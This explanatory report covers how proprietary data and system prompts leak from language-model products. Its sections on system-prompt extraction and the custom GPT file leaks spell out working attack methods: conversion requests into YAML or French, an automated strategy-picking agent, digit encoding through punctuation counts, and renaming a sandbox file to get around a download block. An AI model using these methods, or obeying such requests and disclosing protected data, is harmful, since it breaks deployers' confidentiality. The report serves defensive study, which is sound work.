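# Protecting proprietary data in a language model's context from verbatim export

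## What counts as exporting data from a model's context?

Many companies now put data they sell or keep confidential in a language model's context and let customers ask the model questions. A pharmacist can ask a drug-reference publisher's model about a dose instead of searching a manual, and a recruiter can ask a pay-survey firm's model what engineers earn in Leeds. Customers are meant to get answers based on the data. Verbatim export occurs when they get the protected text or records word for word, or in a form that can be converted back exactly.

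The deployer is the company that builds such a product on a language model and decides what data the model sees. The context is all the text the model reads before it answers: instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved passages and the results of tools. Text in the context is available in full while the model writes its reply, whereas training leaves only patchy traces of most texts.

### How the data reaches the model

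The system prompt consists of the deployer's instructions. The product puts it in the context in full every time, ahead of the user's messages, and usually hides it from the user. In a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up for one purpose, the instructions apply to every conversation, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*.

A knowledge file is a file that a deployer uploads to a custom chatbot for it to consult. A custom GPT accepts up to 20 files of up to 512 MB each, far more than a model can read at once, so most of the text has to be stored in a search index. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the product puts the opening part of a document directly into the context, up to a limit, and sends the rest to a private index, from which it retrieves passages relevant to the user's questions. Some products have also left the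 file itself accessible to users, who were able to download a file of pay data from the chatbot of the salary site Levels.fyi.

OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs. The plugins that replace them carry the same kinds of material under other names. According to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, a plugin can hold skills (folders of instructions with supporting scripts and reference files) and a connection to a server that the deployer runs. When the model calls a tool on that server, the tool returns structured data or text, which enters the context. Only what the tool returns from the collection leaves the deployer's machines.

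For a large collection the usual design is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: the system searches the collection for passages relevant to each question and adds them to the context. Take an invented entry from a drug reference, for a drug that does not exist:

> Tarbexol, adults: 40 mg once daily. Halve the dose when clearance falls below 30 and recheck after two weeks.

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits the collection into chunks, which are the stored passages or records that a search can return. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbouring chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions.

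Now suppose a pharmacist asks how much Tarbexol to give someone with weak kidneys. The system answers in the two stages that *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) describes, retrieval and generation.

1. Some systems first rewrite the question into search terms, here perhaps "Tarbexol dose renal impairment".
2. The embedding model turns the question into a vector q, and the system compares q with the vector d of every chunk, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them: q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).
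3. The system returns the k chunks that match best. This number k is the top-k setting. OpenAI's search returns 10 results by default and 50 at most.
4. Software joins the system prompt, the retrieved chunks and the question into one long prompt.
5. The model reads that prompt and writes the answer.

Step 2 compares meanings, so the pharmacist does not need to know the publisher's vocabulary. In OpenAI's example, the question "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% on semantic similarity with a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969, although they share no words. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares more words with the question but scores 28%.

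The model tells the pharmacist 20 mg once a day, with a check after two weeks. The figure 20 isn't in the entry. The model got it by halving 40, which it could do only because both sentences were in its context in readable form, so encrypting the collection does not solve the problem. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that although encryption can protect the stored vectors from someone who breaks into the database, it does not stop the model from quoting retrieved passages to the user.

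The model also receives much more text than it needs. The version of OpenAI's file search tool documented for its assistants adds up to 20 chunks of 800 tokens each to the context by default. That is up to 16,000 tokens of source text, even if about 30 would answer the question. The deployer can add an instruction not to quote the other 15,970, but this only adds more text to the context and doesn't remove those tokens.

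### Allowed to ask, not allowed to copy

Access control deals with records that a given user should not see at all. An employee who asks the company chatbot about pay should get nothing from a colleague's salary record, neither the wording nor the figure. Access control keeps the record out of that employee's searches, so it never enters the context. This works very well where the permission labels are clean. In an experiment that Liu and colleagues review, Budigi and Sirigiri enforced permissions inside the database and reduced leakage between customers sharing one system from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

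The pharmacist's case is different. She has paid for the drug reference and may ask about any entry in it, so the system is working properly when it puts the Tarbexol entry in the context for her. But she may not take a copy of the reference. A permission check would not stop her from doing so, because she is entitled to every retrieval.

Liu and colleagues built a test system to measure how much copying remains after an access filter is applied. Some documents were off limits to the user, and others could be asked about but not quoted. With no defence, four small open-weight models copied at least 20 consecutive tokens from the source in 64–89% of extraction attempts on documents the user had no right to quote. Filtering out the off-limits documents before generation reduced this to 30–47%. With accurate labels, the filter let no off-limits documents through, so the remaining copying came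 from documents the user could ask about but not quote.

Little of the research on RAG security addresses this problem. Liu and colleagues coded 118 papers that propose protections for RAG systems, and only 16 of them model an authorised user, while 47 assume an outsider probing the system and 39 assume someone planting malicious documents in the collection. Only 21 papers mainly measure whether protected content reached the user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. In 51 papers the attacker gets a single question, and in 11 the attacker can ask several and adapt to the replies, as any subscriber can.

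If the user should not learn even the fact, the problem is access control, and the deployer should deny that user access to the record. The problem is harder when the fact itself is for sale.

### What the owner stands to lose

If the chatbot prints the Tarbexol entry exactly as it appears above, it has exported the publisher's wording. The same is true if it prints the entry in Base64, an encoding that writes any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, or with the words in reverse order, because anyone can recover the original text. A request to output the content in another format, encoding or language is a reformatting request. Translating a French version back into English would not restore the publisher's exact words, so translating prose falls outside verbatim export as defined here, although copyright owners normally control translations too.

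Suppose instead that the chatbot tells the pharmacist to use 20 mg a day and test again in two weeks. This reveals the facts in the entry without copying its wording. Revealing a single entry this way is no loss, since the pharmacist paid for that information. It becomes a loss when the reply gives much more than the question called for, or when the same account asks about every drug in turn.

A publisher can lose its collection even if none of its prose is copied, because a rival who has the dose, cut-off and recheck interval for 3,000 drugs can run a competing service. The rival can get this data through piecemeal extraction, which means rebuilding a collection from the answers to many separate questions. Each reply can look like ordinary use.

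How much harm each loss does depends on the material. In prose, such as a textbook chapter or a signed clinical commentary, the wording carries much of the value, so a publisher may accept a fair summary but object strongly to a reprint. Tables have almost no wording. In a table, the Tarbexol entry would be a row of four figures: a dose of 40, a cut-off of 30, a reduction of 0.5 and a recheck after 14 days. Any sentence that states those figures reproduces the row exactly, so a paraphrase of a table row is already verbatim export. A single row is usually worth little, but the damage grows with the number of rows.

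A system prompt is a single text, so there is no collection to rebuild. A competitor who wants a chatbot that behaves the same way needs the prompt's rules but not its exact wording, so a careful paraphrase does nearly as much harm as a verbatim copy.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers in this field use several scores, and a defence can do well on one but fail on another. For example, a filter can remove the copied wording while the facts still leak.

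The simplest score is the length of the longest run of consecutive words or tokens that an answer shares with the source. For example, the reply "Halve the dose if clearance drops below 30, then recheck after two weeks" shares at most four consecutive words, "recheck after two weeks", with the 13-word second sentence of the Tarbexol entry. Researchers usually fix a length and count how often answers reach it. Liu and colleagues use 20 tokens for their main results. The chosen length affects the measured rate. With no defence and the same search method, the model Mistral-7B copied at least 5 tokens in 93.8% of cases and at least 20 in 64.1%. The score also misses encoded copies unless someone decodes the answer first. In three-question attacks on an undefended Qwen3-8B, 55.0% of sessions showed a 20-token copy before decoding and 72.5% did after.

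ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap, is less affected by small edits. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the source has m and the answer has n, then recall is L/m, precision is L/n, and the usual score is their harmonic mean, 2L/(m + n). In the reply above, L is 10 and both texts have 13 words, so the score is 20/26, or 0.77, even though the longest copied span is only four words. A freer paraphrase, "In weak kidneys use 20 mg daily and test again a fortnight later", shares only the word "and" with the source and scores 0.08.

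Semantic similarity detects that kind of rewording. It is the cosine from step 2, taken between the vectors of the answer and the source. However, a reply with the right topic and the wrong dose can still score high. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, report both kinds of score, on the grounds that word overlap can miss a paraphrase and semantic similarity can miss direct copying.

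These three measures compare an answer with a source. Coverage is the share of a collection's chunks that the system has retrieved at least once during a series of questions. If the collection D holds |D| chunks and question t retrieves the set Rₜ, coverage after T questions is |R₁ ∪ … ∪ R_T| / |D|. Coverage is easy to confuse with the retrieval score of Qi and colleagues, which measures how efficient the questions were. For an attack on the whole collection, that score divides the same count of distinct chunks by the total number of chunks returned, including repeats. If 100 questions return 10 chunks each, 600 of the 1,000 results are distinct, and the collection holds 12,000 chunks, the retrieval score is 60% and the coverage is 5%.

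Coverage can overstate or understate how much text the user has obtained. It counts chunks retrieved into the context even if the model never writes them out, so Qi and colleagues also compute a combined score that counts a chunk only when the answer reproduces it closely enough. Coverage understates exposure when chunks overlap. With OpenAI's default of 800-token chunks and 400 tokens of overlap, every other chunk is enough to hold the entire file, so a coverage of about 50% can mean the user has all of the text.

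The last measure is the share of hidden facts recovered. For each document in their test, Liu and colleagues had people write three questions that the attacker never saw, then checked how many of the answers appeared in the extracted text. For the Tarbexol entry, the questions might cover the reduced dose, the kidney cut-off and the time until the recheck. The free paraphrase above gives the dose and the interval but omits the cut-off, so a person would score it two out of three. A program searching for the exact words "two weeks" would miss "a fortnight" and score it one. When human raters judged 192 pairs of sources and replies, the exact-match test flagged only 51.8% of the replies in which the raters had found some recovery. False alarms were rare, so a published figure for recovered facts is best taken as a minimum.

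## How easily can users get the system prompt out?

Users can extract protected text from the system prompts of many language models sold in 2026 with one well-chosen message. The newest models from the largest developers resist extraction much better, but cheaper or older models offer little of that protection.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) notes that GitHub repositories hold the extracted system prompts of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. It also cites a study by Ogundoyin and colleagues that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to system prompt extraction. OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering company, has sued over alleged attempts by competitors to extract its prompt.

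### Why a model discloses its instructions

Suppose the drug-reference publisher's system prompt instructs the model to answer only from the reference, recommend the publisher's dose calculator, and never reveal these instructions. The model receives these instructions and the pharmacist's message as one sequence of tokens. Labels mark which text came from the deployer and which from the user, but Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out that these labels are only conventions. Nothing in the model's architecture separates privileged from untrusted text, so the model has to learn the difference in training.

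Developers train models to prioritize system instructions over a user's instructions, and a user's instructions over anything in a retrieved document. They call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. Because models learn to follow it through training, they can fail to do so on requests unlike those in the training data.

An instruction to keep the system prompt secret also competes with training that rewards the model for doing what users ask. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts extraction strategies by the weakness they exploit. Persuasive strategies exploit the conflict between helpfulness and secrecy. For example, a user might claim to be an auditor who needs to see the configuration. Structural strategies put the request in a form the model has not learned to refuse, such as another language or a file format.

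### What an automated attacker recovered

In January 2026 Zheng and colleagues set an automated agent against 41 commercial models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through one interface. The agent had 28 hand-designed strategies, of which 14 used a single message and 14 spread the request over several turns. The strategies stayed fixed, and the agent learned only which of them to try next on each model, with a budget of 20 attempts. It picked the strategy with the highest value of

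r̄ + √2 · √(ln N / n)

where r̄ is the strategy's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it and N is the total number of attempts. The second term favours strategies that the agent has hardly used. After ten failures, a strategy with five of those attempts scores 0.96 and a strategy with one scores 2.15, so the agent turns to the less-used strategy.

The researchers report extracting the system prompt from all 41 models. A single message asking the model to reflect on its guidelines was enough for 33 of them. The other eight, mostly GPT models, needed a longer conversation.

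However, the researchers did not have the true system prompt for most models, so they judged success by how closely the extractions matched each other, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. One score measured agreement between repeated attempts with the same strategy, another measured agreement between different strategies, and an average of at least 0.7 counted as success. At a threshold of 0.85, only 19 of the 41 models pass.

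Agreement between two extractions is weaker evidence than a comparison with the original prompt. They can agree because both reproduce the prompt, or because the model gave the same stock description of itself twice. In the researchers' worked example, two replies that score 0.891 both describe an assistant that is helpful, honest and unwilling to assist with harmful requests. Almost any chatbot could give that description without a system prompt. Consistent answers can also be false. Six of the 41 models never named their real developer, however the researchers asked.

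However, the researchers graded 68% of extractions as containing little beyond a basic identity and general guidelines. Another 29% contained detailed rules and priorities. Only Grok produced actual prompt text, which they report as 2% of extractions.

The researchers could check the extracted text against the real prompt for a few targets. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and the text extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 with it. For two coding assistants with public source code, the scores were 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. Where the researchers knew the true prompt, agreement between attempts had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to that prompt. This supports using agreement to judge extractions from products with a substantial prompt, but not from a bare model that may be describing its training.

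The most useful part of the study for a deployer is a controlled test on four models with known system prompts. Zheng and colleagues ran it with no defence, with a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, and with a long instruction that listed the known attack strategies and explained how to recognise and respond to them. The scores measure how similar the extracted text is to the true prompt, so lower is better.

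| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Attack-aware instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction cut the average score by 6.0% and did slightly worse than no instruction on Claude. The attack-aware instruction cut it by 18.4%. Two texts on the same subject already score well above zero, so a score of 0.587 doesn't mean that 58.7% of the prompt leaked. But neither instruction reliably prevented a good paraphrase, which is often all a competitor needs. The attack-aware instruction described much the same strategies that the attacker used, so it may do less against new ones.

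### Why reformatting requests work

A model that refuses to show its system prompt may still output the same text when a user asks for it as a settings file. The conversion request looks like the formatting work models constantly do with text in their context, rather than an explicit request to reveal the prompt. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) argues that refusal training responds mainly to the apparent purpose of a request, so the model treats the conversion as harmless even though its output will contain the protected text.

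Settings files are especially well suited to extracting a system prompt because the prompt already works like a set of settings. The publisher's prompt might come out with labelled lines for the assistant's role, the permitted source and the calculator, with the original wording after each label. Removing the labels would restore the text, so this is verbatim export.

To measure the effect, Sahu and colleagues wrote 80 system prompts for uses such as finance and healthcare, each with a sensitive item such as an access key. They kept the 46 that the models protected when asked directly. They then sent the same conversion request each time, changing only the format. A separate language model judged each reply, counting a full copy, a fragment or a paraphrase as a leak. The percentages therefore measure how often anything protected leaked, and the rate of full copies can't be higher.

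The team also had a reasoning model rewrite each system prompt and repeated the test. The rewritten prompts instructed the model not to reveal any part of the secret or anything that would let someone reconstruct it, to refuse requests that would expose it, and to put this rule above every user request. The table shows leakage before and after the rewrite. YAML and JSON are common formats for settings and data.

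| Model | YAML | JSON | Base64 | Morse code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96% → 63% | 24% → 4% | 9% → 0% | 7% → 2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 85% → 35% | 59% → 11% | 4% → 0% | 20% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% → 4% | 37% → 7% | 4% → 2% | 9% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% → 54% | 67% → 57% | 9% → 4% | 15% → 13% |
| Mistral Small | 66% → 24% | 69% → 14% | 21% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 77% → 50% | 53% → 7% | 17% → 0% | 20% → 0% |
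| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 50% → 29% | 59% → 21% | 26% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

In Sahu and colleagues' results for single structured formats, leakage exceeds 90% only for GPT-4.1-mini, although they describe leakage through structured formats as often exceeding that rate. The average for YAML across the seven models is about 75%, which is still very high for prompts that every model had just protected.

Base64 and Morse code disguise the letters more thoroughly, but requests for them leaked much less. This fits the explanation that the apparent task matters more than the disguise. Encoded text is still a concern because it can get past a filter that looks for the original words. Small wording changes, such as adding one word to the conversion request or asking for "the" instructions instead of "your" instructions, could also change the result considerably.

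Rewriting the system prompt halved average YAML leakage, to about 37%. It almost eliminated leaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash but helped much less on Llama 3 8B, where over half of the YAML and JSON requests still extracted the prompt. A deployer can run the same conversion test on its own prompt before launch, and rewriting the prompt takes very little effort. But none of the seven models tested was near the frontier when the study appeared in April 2026, and the researchers deliberately avoided models that reason at length before answering.

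### How much depends on the model

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues ran a much broader test, called Nevan, on 363 models listed on OpenRouter on 6 October 2026. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, including through translation. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to extract the code. Only an exact copy counted as a success, so scoring needed no judge or similarity threshold.

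The agent got the code from 296 models, or 82%. It failed on 50, and another 17 were unusable for the test, for example because they only handled audio. A request to translate the instructions into French worked on 116 models. A request to rewrite them in simpler English, keeping the code unchanged, worked on 67 more. Each model left the pool once the agent had its code, and the French request came first, so these numbers don't show that French works better than English.

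The 50 models that resisted extraction include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The team tried many more reformatting requests on the difficult models, with 601 conversations that asked for the text as program code, configuration or data, and 544 that used other languages and localisation. None of them produced the code. These results differ greatly from those for the small and older models in the encoding study.

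A deployer can't tell how well a model resists system prompt extraction from the developer's name or version number alone. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 revealed the code. So did GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although GPT-5 did not.

A success in Nevan's test proves that the model disclosed the code at least once, but a failure doesn't rule out disclosure under other attempts. The test may understate leakage because it didn't count partial, encoded or paraphrased disclosures. It may also overstate the danger to some real secrets, because the code was a random string with no meaning, and a model might be less likely to disclose an obvious credit-card number.

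OpenAI's own reports are consistent with the improvement in its newest models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which a malicious user tries to extract a secret from the system prompt, and reports that gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main models, had become worse on instruction-hierarchy tests. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes later training specifically on conflicts between instructions, and lists system prompt extraction among the problems that a firm hierarchy should address. OpenAI reports that this training raised GPT-5 Mini's score for conflicts between system and user instructions from 0.84 to 0.95, but lowered its win rate against the older o1 in ordinary chat from 0.71 to 0.66.

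By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of automated attacks in which a user tried to override higher-priority instructions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% robustness for GPT-6 Astra on instruction-hierarchy tests.

These figures cover all attempts to override instructions, so they are not extraction rates. They are also averages over attempts, and a determined user can make many. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.01%, that chance is about 10% after 1,000 attempts and 63% after 10,000. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one version of a request will probably resist similar ones. Still, a product with many users should plan for some attempts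 to succeed.

### Watching the questions for signs of extraction

If a model leaks its system prompt easily, the deployer can put a detector in front of it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector that checks each question before the model receives it. The paper starts from the premise that attackers often rephrase the same request many times, and that each version can look innocent on its own.

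1. A classifier scores every question by itself and blocks obvious extraction attempts.
2. The software links each remaining question to the most similar earlier question in the session, provided the similarity is high enough.
3. It adds up the similarities within each linked group and uses a statistical test to find groups with unusually high totals.
4. A small neural network examines the pattern of links in those groups. It has to separate extraction from legitimate repetition, such as a user making one edit after another to the same text. If it detects extraction, AdvGuard blocks further questions in that session.

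Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard against two automated attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Without a defence, the attacks reconstructed the system prompt exactly in 73–95% of cases, depending on the attack and the model. With AdvGuard, they succeeded in at most 1%. In separate tests with innocent questions mixed in, AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to about 3.4% of those questions, although the rate was below 1% in most of the single-question tests.

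The protected models were GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, all far less capable than current products. AdvGuard also evaluates each session separately, and it was not tested against attackers who spread their questions over several accounts.

The Nevan results suggest a more basic problem. At least 268 of the 296 models revealed the code in a conversation of one message, but AdvGuard analyses a group of linked questions only once it contains 30. Only the classifier in step 1 can stop a single message. Nayan and colleagues tested only English prompts, so their results don't show whether that classifier would catch a request in French.

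### Secrets that leak from unrelated answers

A model that refuses every request for a secret can still reveal it indirectly. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a number to protect. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as a list of random four-digit numbers, and worked out the secret from the replies.

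The likely explanation is that a model with orders to protect a number avoids writing it, even where it would sometimes appear by chance. Fairoze and colleagues call this suppression and measure it as

1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

where P(secret) is how often the model writes the secret among the N-digit numbers it produces. A two-digit secret should appear once in every 100 random numbers. If it appears once in every 500, suppression is 1 − 0.002/0.01, or 0.8.

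An attacker can learn to read the resulting pattern. Fairoze and colleagues queried the same model with many secrets they chose, trained a small language model to predict each secret from the replies, and tested it on secrets it had not seen. The small model recovered every two-digit secret on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Claude Opus 4.6, it also recovered 82% of four-digit secrets in full, where guessing would succeed once in 10,000 tries. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast showed no measurable leakage for secrets of four digits or more.

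When the researchers put several numbers in the context and told the model to protect one of them, the attack could recover only the protected number. More forceful wording could increase the leakage. On Claude Opus 4.6, the attack predicted 5.4% of digits correctly under a short secrecy instruction, no better than guessing, and 64.3% under a long policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked strongly regardless of the wording.

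Following the advice to write longer and more explicit secrecy rules could expose a short number to this attack, even though such rules reduced leakage through reformatting in the encoding study. Neither team tested both attacks on the same models, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger in practice.

The attack works only if the attacker knows how many digits the secret has and the deployer has told the model to protect that particular value. Open-ended questions leaked almost nothing, and Fairoze and colleagues did not attempt to recover free text. The results matter for a discount limit or an access code in the system prompt, but they give no reason to think that anyone could reconstruct a paragraph this way.

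The same team also tried a more active method, closer to a reformatting request, in which an automated attacker tried to persuade a personal assistant to express the digits of a US Social Security number as counts of a punctuation mark. The attacker obtained all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model gave the number when asked directly. So a model can refuse familiar conversions and still comply with a newly invented encoding.

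### When the system prompt contains data

In most of these experiments, the model protects a code that no honest user needs, so it can refuse every question about the code without becoming less useful. A deployer that puts its data in the system prompt faces a harder problem, because the model has to use that data to answer questions.

Suppose the publisher puts a dose table for 200 drugs in the system prompt. Every conversation then begins with all 200 rows in the context, even if the pharmacist only asks about Tarbexol. The publisher can't tell the model to keep the rows secret, only to limit how many it reveals at once.

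The table is also easier to export than the instructions around it. It is already structured data, so a request for another format looks natural. Rewording the rows would still copy the figures. Most of the extractions in *Just Ask* were vague summaries. A summary like that would be a minor loss for a set of instructions, but a summary of a dose table is useful to a rival only if it includes the doses.

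Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise deployers to leave out of the system prompt anything they would not want users or the public to see, however strongly the prompt tells the model to protect it. They also recommend enforcing important rules in software outside the model. Passwords and access keys are simple to leave out, because the software that connects to a database can hold the key and the model never needs to read it.

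The publisher can similarly keep its dose table on its own server and give the model a tool that returns one row at a time. If the pharmacist then gets the model to print its entire context, she obtains the instructions and the entry for Tarbexol. To get the other 199 rows, she has to make the tool fetch them, and the publisher's server can count those requests.

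## When can a user download the whole file?

In November 2023 the salary site Levels.fyi uploaded a spreadsheet of pay at technology companies to a custom GPT so that the GPT could draw charts for users. Users soon found that they could download the spreadsheet by asking for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) reports that this took two simple requests, one for a list of the uploaded files and one for the download. In the article's own test of another custom GPT, a single request was enough.

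A download is the most complete form of verbatim export. The user gets every row, including rows no one would have thought to ask about, and can sort and search them without the chatbot.

### Five routes out of a custom GPT

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) present the most thorough study of these leaks in *When GPT Spills the Tea*. They treated a custom GPT as a web application and looked for file data in everything OpenAI's servers sent to the user's browser. They started with the store listings of 651,022 custom GPTs, collected in July 2024. About 24% of these GPTs had knowledge files, averaging four each. The team then held automated conversations with 1,466 GPTs and recorded both the visible replies and the underlying messages.

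The store listing exposed the least information. When a user searched the store, the server sent the browser the number of files in each GPT and the files' types and ID numbers, none of which the page needed.

Starting a conversation also exposed the files' titles and sizes. The server sent them in its first message to the browser. The page did not display this message, but anyone monitoring the connection could read it. A competitor can sometimes learn from a title alone which book or dataset a chatbot relies on.

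The third route exposed the text itself. When a GPT used its built-in search tool, the server sent the browser the full content of some files. This affected 55.3% of the knowledge files in the tested GPTs. The server sent the smallest files first and left out the rest once the total reached about 100,000 tokens. The result was the same whether the researchers asked for the files or sent a message containing only a space. Instructing the model to keep the files secret can't prevent this, because the text reaches the browser even if the model doesn't repeat any of it.

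The fourth route was OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which let users download the original files. This tool lets a GPT write and run programs in a sandbox, a temporary computing environment separated from the rest of the platform.

The last route was to ask the model about its files. Shen and colleagues could check the answers because the other routes had revealed the true titles. The titles the models gave were 84.2% accurate with the code tool enabled and 65.4% accurate without it. Some replies left files out, and others named files that did not exist. Earlier studies had generally counted a reply as a leak if it named a file, so their success rates may include invented files.

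These routes depended on how OpenAI had built the platform. The team also uploaded test files to two other chatbot platforms, Poe and FlowGPT. Poe displayed the files' titles and content in a sources window that any user could open, while FlowGPT revealed nothing.

### Why copying a file unlocked it

By the time of the study, OpenAI had blocked the simple download that worked on the Levels.fyi chatbot. A user could still get a GPT to produce a link to a knowledge file, but the link returned an error for everyone except the GPT's builder.

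The block covered only the original file. The code tool placed the knowledge files in the sandbox, where the model's programs could read them. If a user had the model copy a file under a new name, the platform treated the copy as a new file and let the user download it. Security specialists call this broken access control. The platform restricted who could have the file but permitted an operation that produced an unrestricted copy.

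Shen and colleagues tried this on 450 randomly chosen GPTs with knowledge files. They obtained original files from 284 of the 296 GPTs with the code tool enabled, and from none of the 154 without it. From the first group they downloaded 1,177 of 1,266 files. Applying the same success rate to every GPT in their survey with both knowledge files and the code tool, they estimated that about 79,800 GPTs were exposed.

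Six of the 12 failures were technical, because those GPTs could not produce a working download link for any file. In the other six, the builder had told the model not to disclose its files, and the model refused to provide a link. The researchers could still read file content from these six GPTs through the search tool.

Those refusals show that an instruction can sometimes stop the model from making the copy, but it works unevenly and can't change what the platform allows once a copy exists. The team took three secrecy instructions from the GPTs that had refused and tested each on four files, first alone and then combined with each of three ordinary system prompts. One, a long confidentiality policy, protected every file when used alone but none when combined with any of the ordinary prompts. A short instruction that expressly ruled out downloading and copying did best, with no leaks in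 three of the four set-ups and a 25% leakage rate in the other. The test was small, and it gives a builder no way to predict which wording will work with a particular prompt.

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post on a security blog, reports a separate fault, which was that all the GPTs one person used shared a sandbox. Once a GPT ran the code tool, its knowledge files became available to that person's other GPTs. The user could then look for the files through a second GPT, where the first builder's secrecy instructions did not apply.

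Only OpenAI could fix these faults, by making copies inherit the original's restrictions and by separating the sandboxes. A builder could switch off the code tool, which stopped every download in the study. But the tool runs calculations and generates charts, and Levels.fyi wanted its chatbot to draw charts from a spreadsheet.

### What the leaked files contained

Two of the researchers read 566 leaked PDFs. They classed 163, or 28.80%, as infringing because each carried an explicit notice forbidding reproduction. Another 365, such as lecture slides, research papers and openly licensed documents, looked legitimate, and 38 were unclear. The paper's abstract describes the 28.80% as a share of all leaked files, but it is a share of only these PDFs.

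The 163 files included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, training material for certification exams priced at over $2,000, and internal annual information forms from a listed company worth about $400 million. The figure is only a rough guide to how much of the material belonged to someone else, because a copyright notice doesn't prove that the uploader lacked permission, and a work can be under copyright without a notice. Still, many of the publishers had probably never agreed to the upload, so they had no chance to choose safer settings.

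### Copying the text without the file

Switching off the code tool left another way to copy the data. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extracted text from 25 custom GPTs in fields such as law, finance and medicine, in tests they describe as current in March 2024 (*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*). They had each GPT suggest questions about its subject, used one to search its files, and told the model to print the results. This worked on the first query for 17 GPTs and on the second for the other eight. Queries produced about 750 words on average.

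The team also measured this kind of copying in ten open-weight models connected to a collection of new Wikipedia articles. The ROUGE-L score between the model's reply and the retrieved passages ranged from 46% for SOLAR 10.7B to 99% for Qwen1.5 72B. In four models, training to follow instructions made the model better at copying on request, raising the score by an average of 66 percentage points over the same model without that training.

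On Llama 3 8B, a system prompt that told the model not to repeat its context reduced the share of text that the researchers could reconstruct only from 88.9% to 87.6%. Changing how the model handled the order of its input, so that it no longer gave extra weight to the most recent instruction, reduced the share to 58.0%. Using both measures reduced it to 52.3%.

These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. The newest models from the largest developers are much better at protecting a system prompt, but they may not protect retrieved passages equally well, because they have to use those passages to answer.

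Qi, Zhang and colleagues also tried to rebuild two whole collections with 100 questions each. One was the first Harry Potter book, which was in the files of an existing custom GPT. The other was their set of Wikipedia articles, which they uploaded to a GPT of their own. Multiplying the share recovered by the length of each collection gives the approximate number of words:

| | Harry Potter book | Wikipedia articles |
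|---|---|---|
| Length | 77,000 words | 1,569,000 words |
| Share recovered | 41.73% | 3.22% |
| Words recovered | about 32,000 | about 51,000 |

The researchers recovered more text from the Wikipedia articles than from the book, although the share recovered was 13 times smaller. A larger collection takes more questions to copy, but each question can be just as productive. At 750 words per reply, 100 questions can return at most 75,000 words, nearly the length of the book but less than 5% of the articles. At the researchers' rate of about 500 new words per question, recovering all the articles would take more than 3,000 questions. Repeated passages would raise that number, and better-chosen questions could lower it.

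The two tests differed in more than size. For the book, the team knew the contents and asked for questions on every chapter, while for the articles they simulated a user who knew nothing about the collection. The model had probably also seen the book in training. Llama 2 models copied Harry Potter more accurately than the new Wikipedia articles, with ROUGE-L scores about nine points higher on average. The gap between 41.73% and 3.22% therefore overstates the protection that size alone provides.

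A knowledge file's size does not protect it from the code-tool fault, because a user who could copy the file in the sandbox got all of it at once.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI responded to the first reports by warning builders on the upload screen that conversations could include file contents and that users could download files when the code tool was on. The warning was in place by 14 November 2023, four days after The Decoder published its article.

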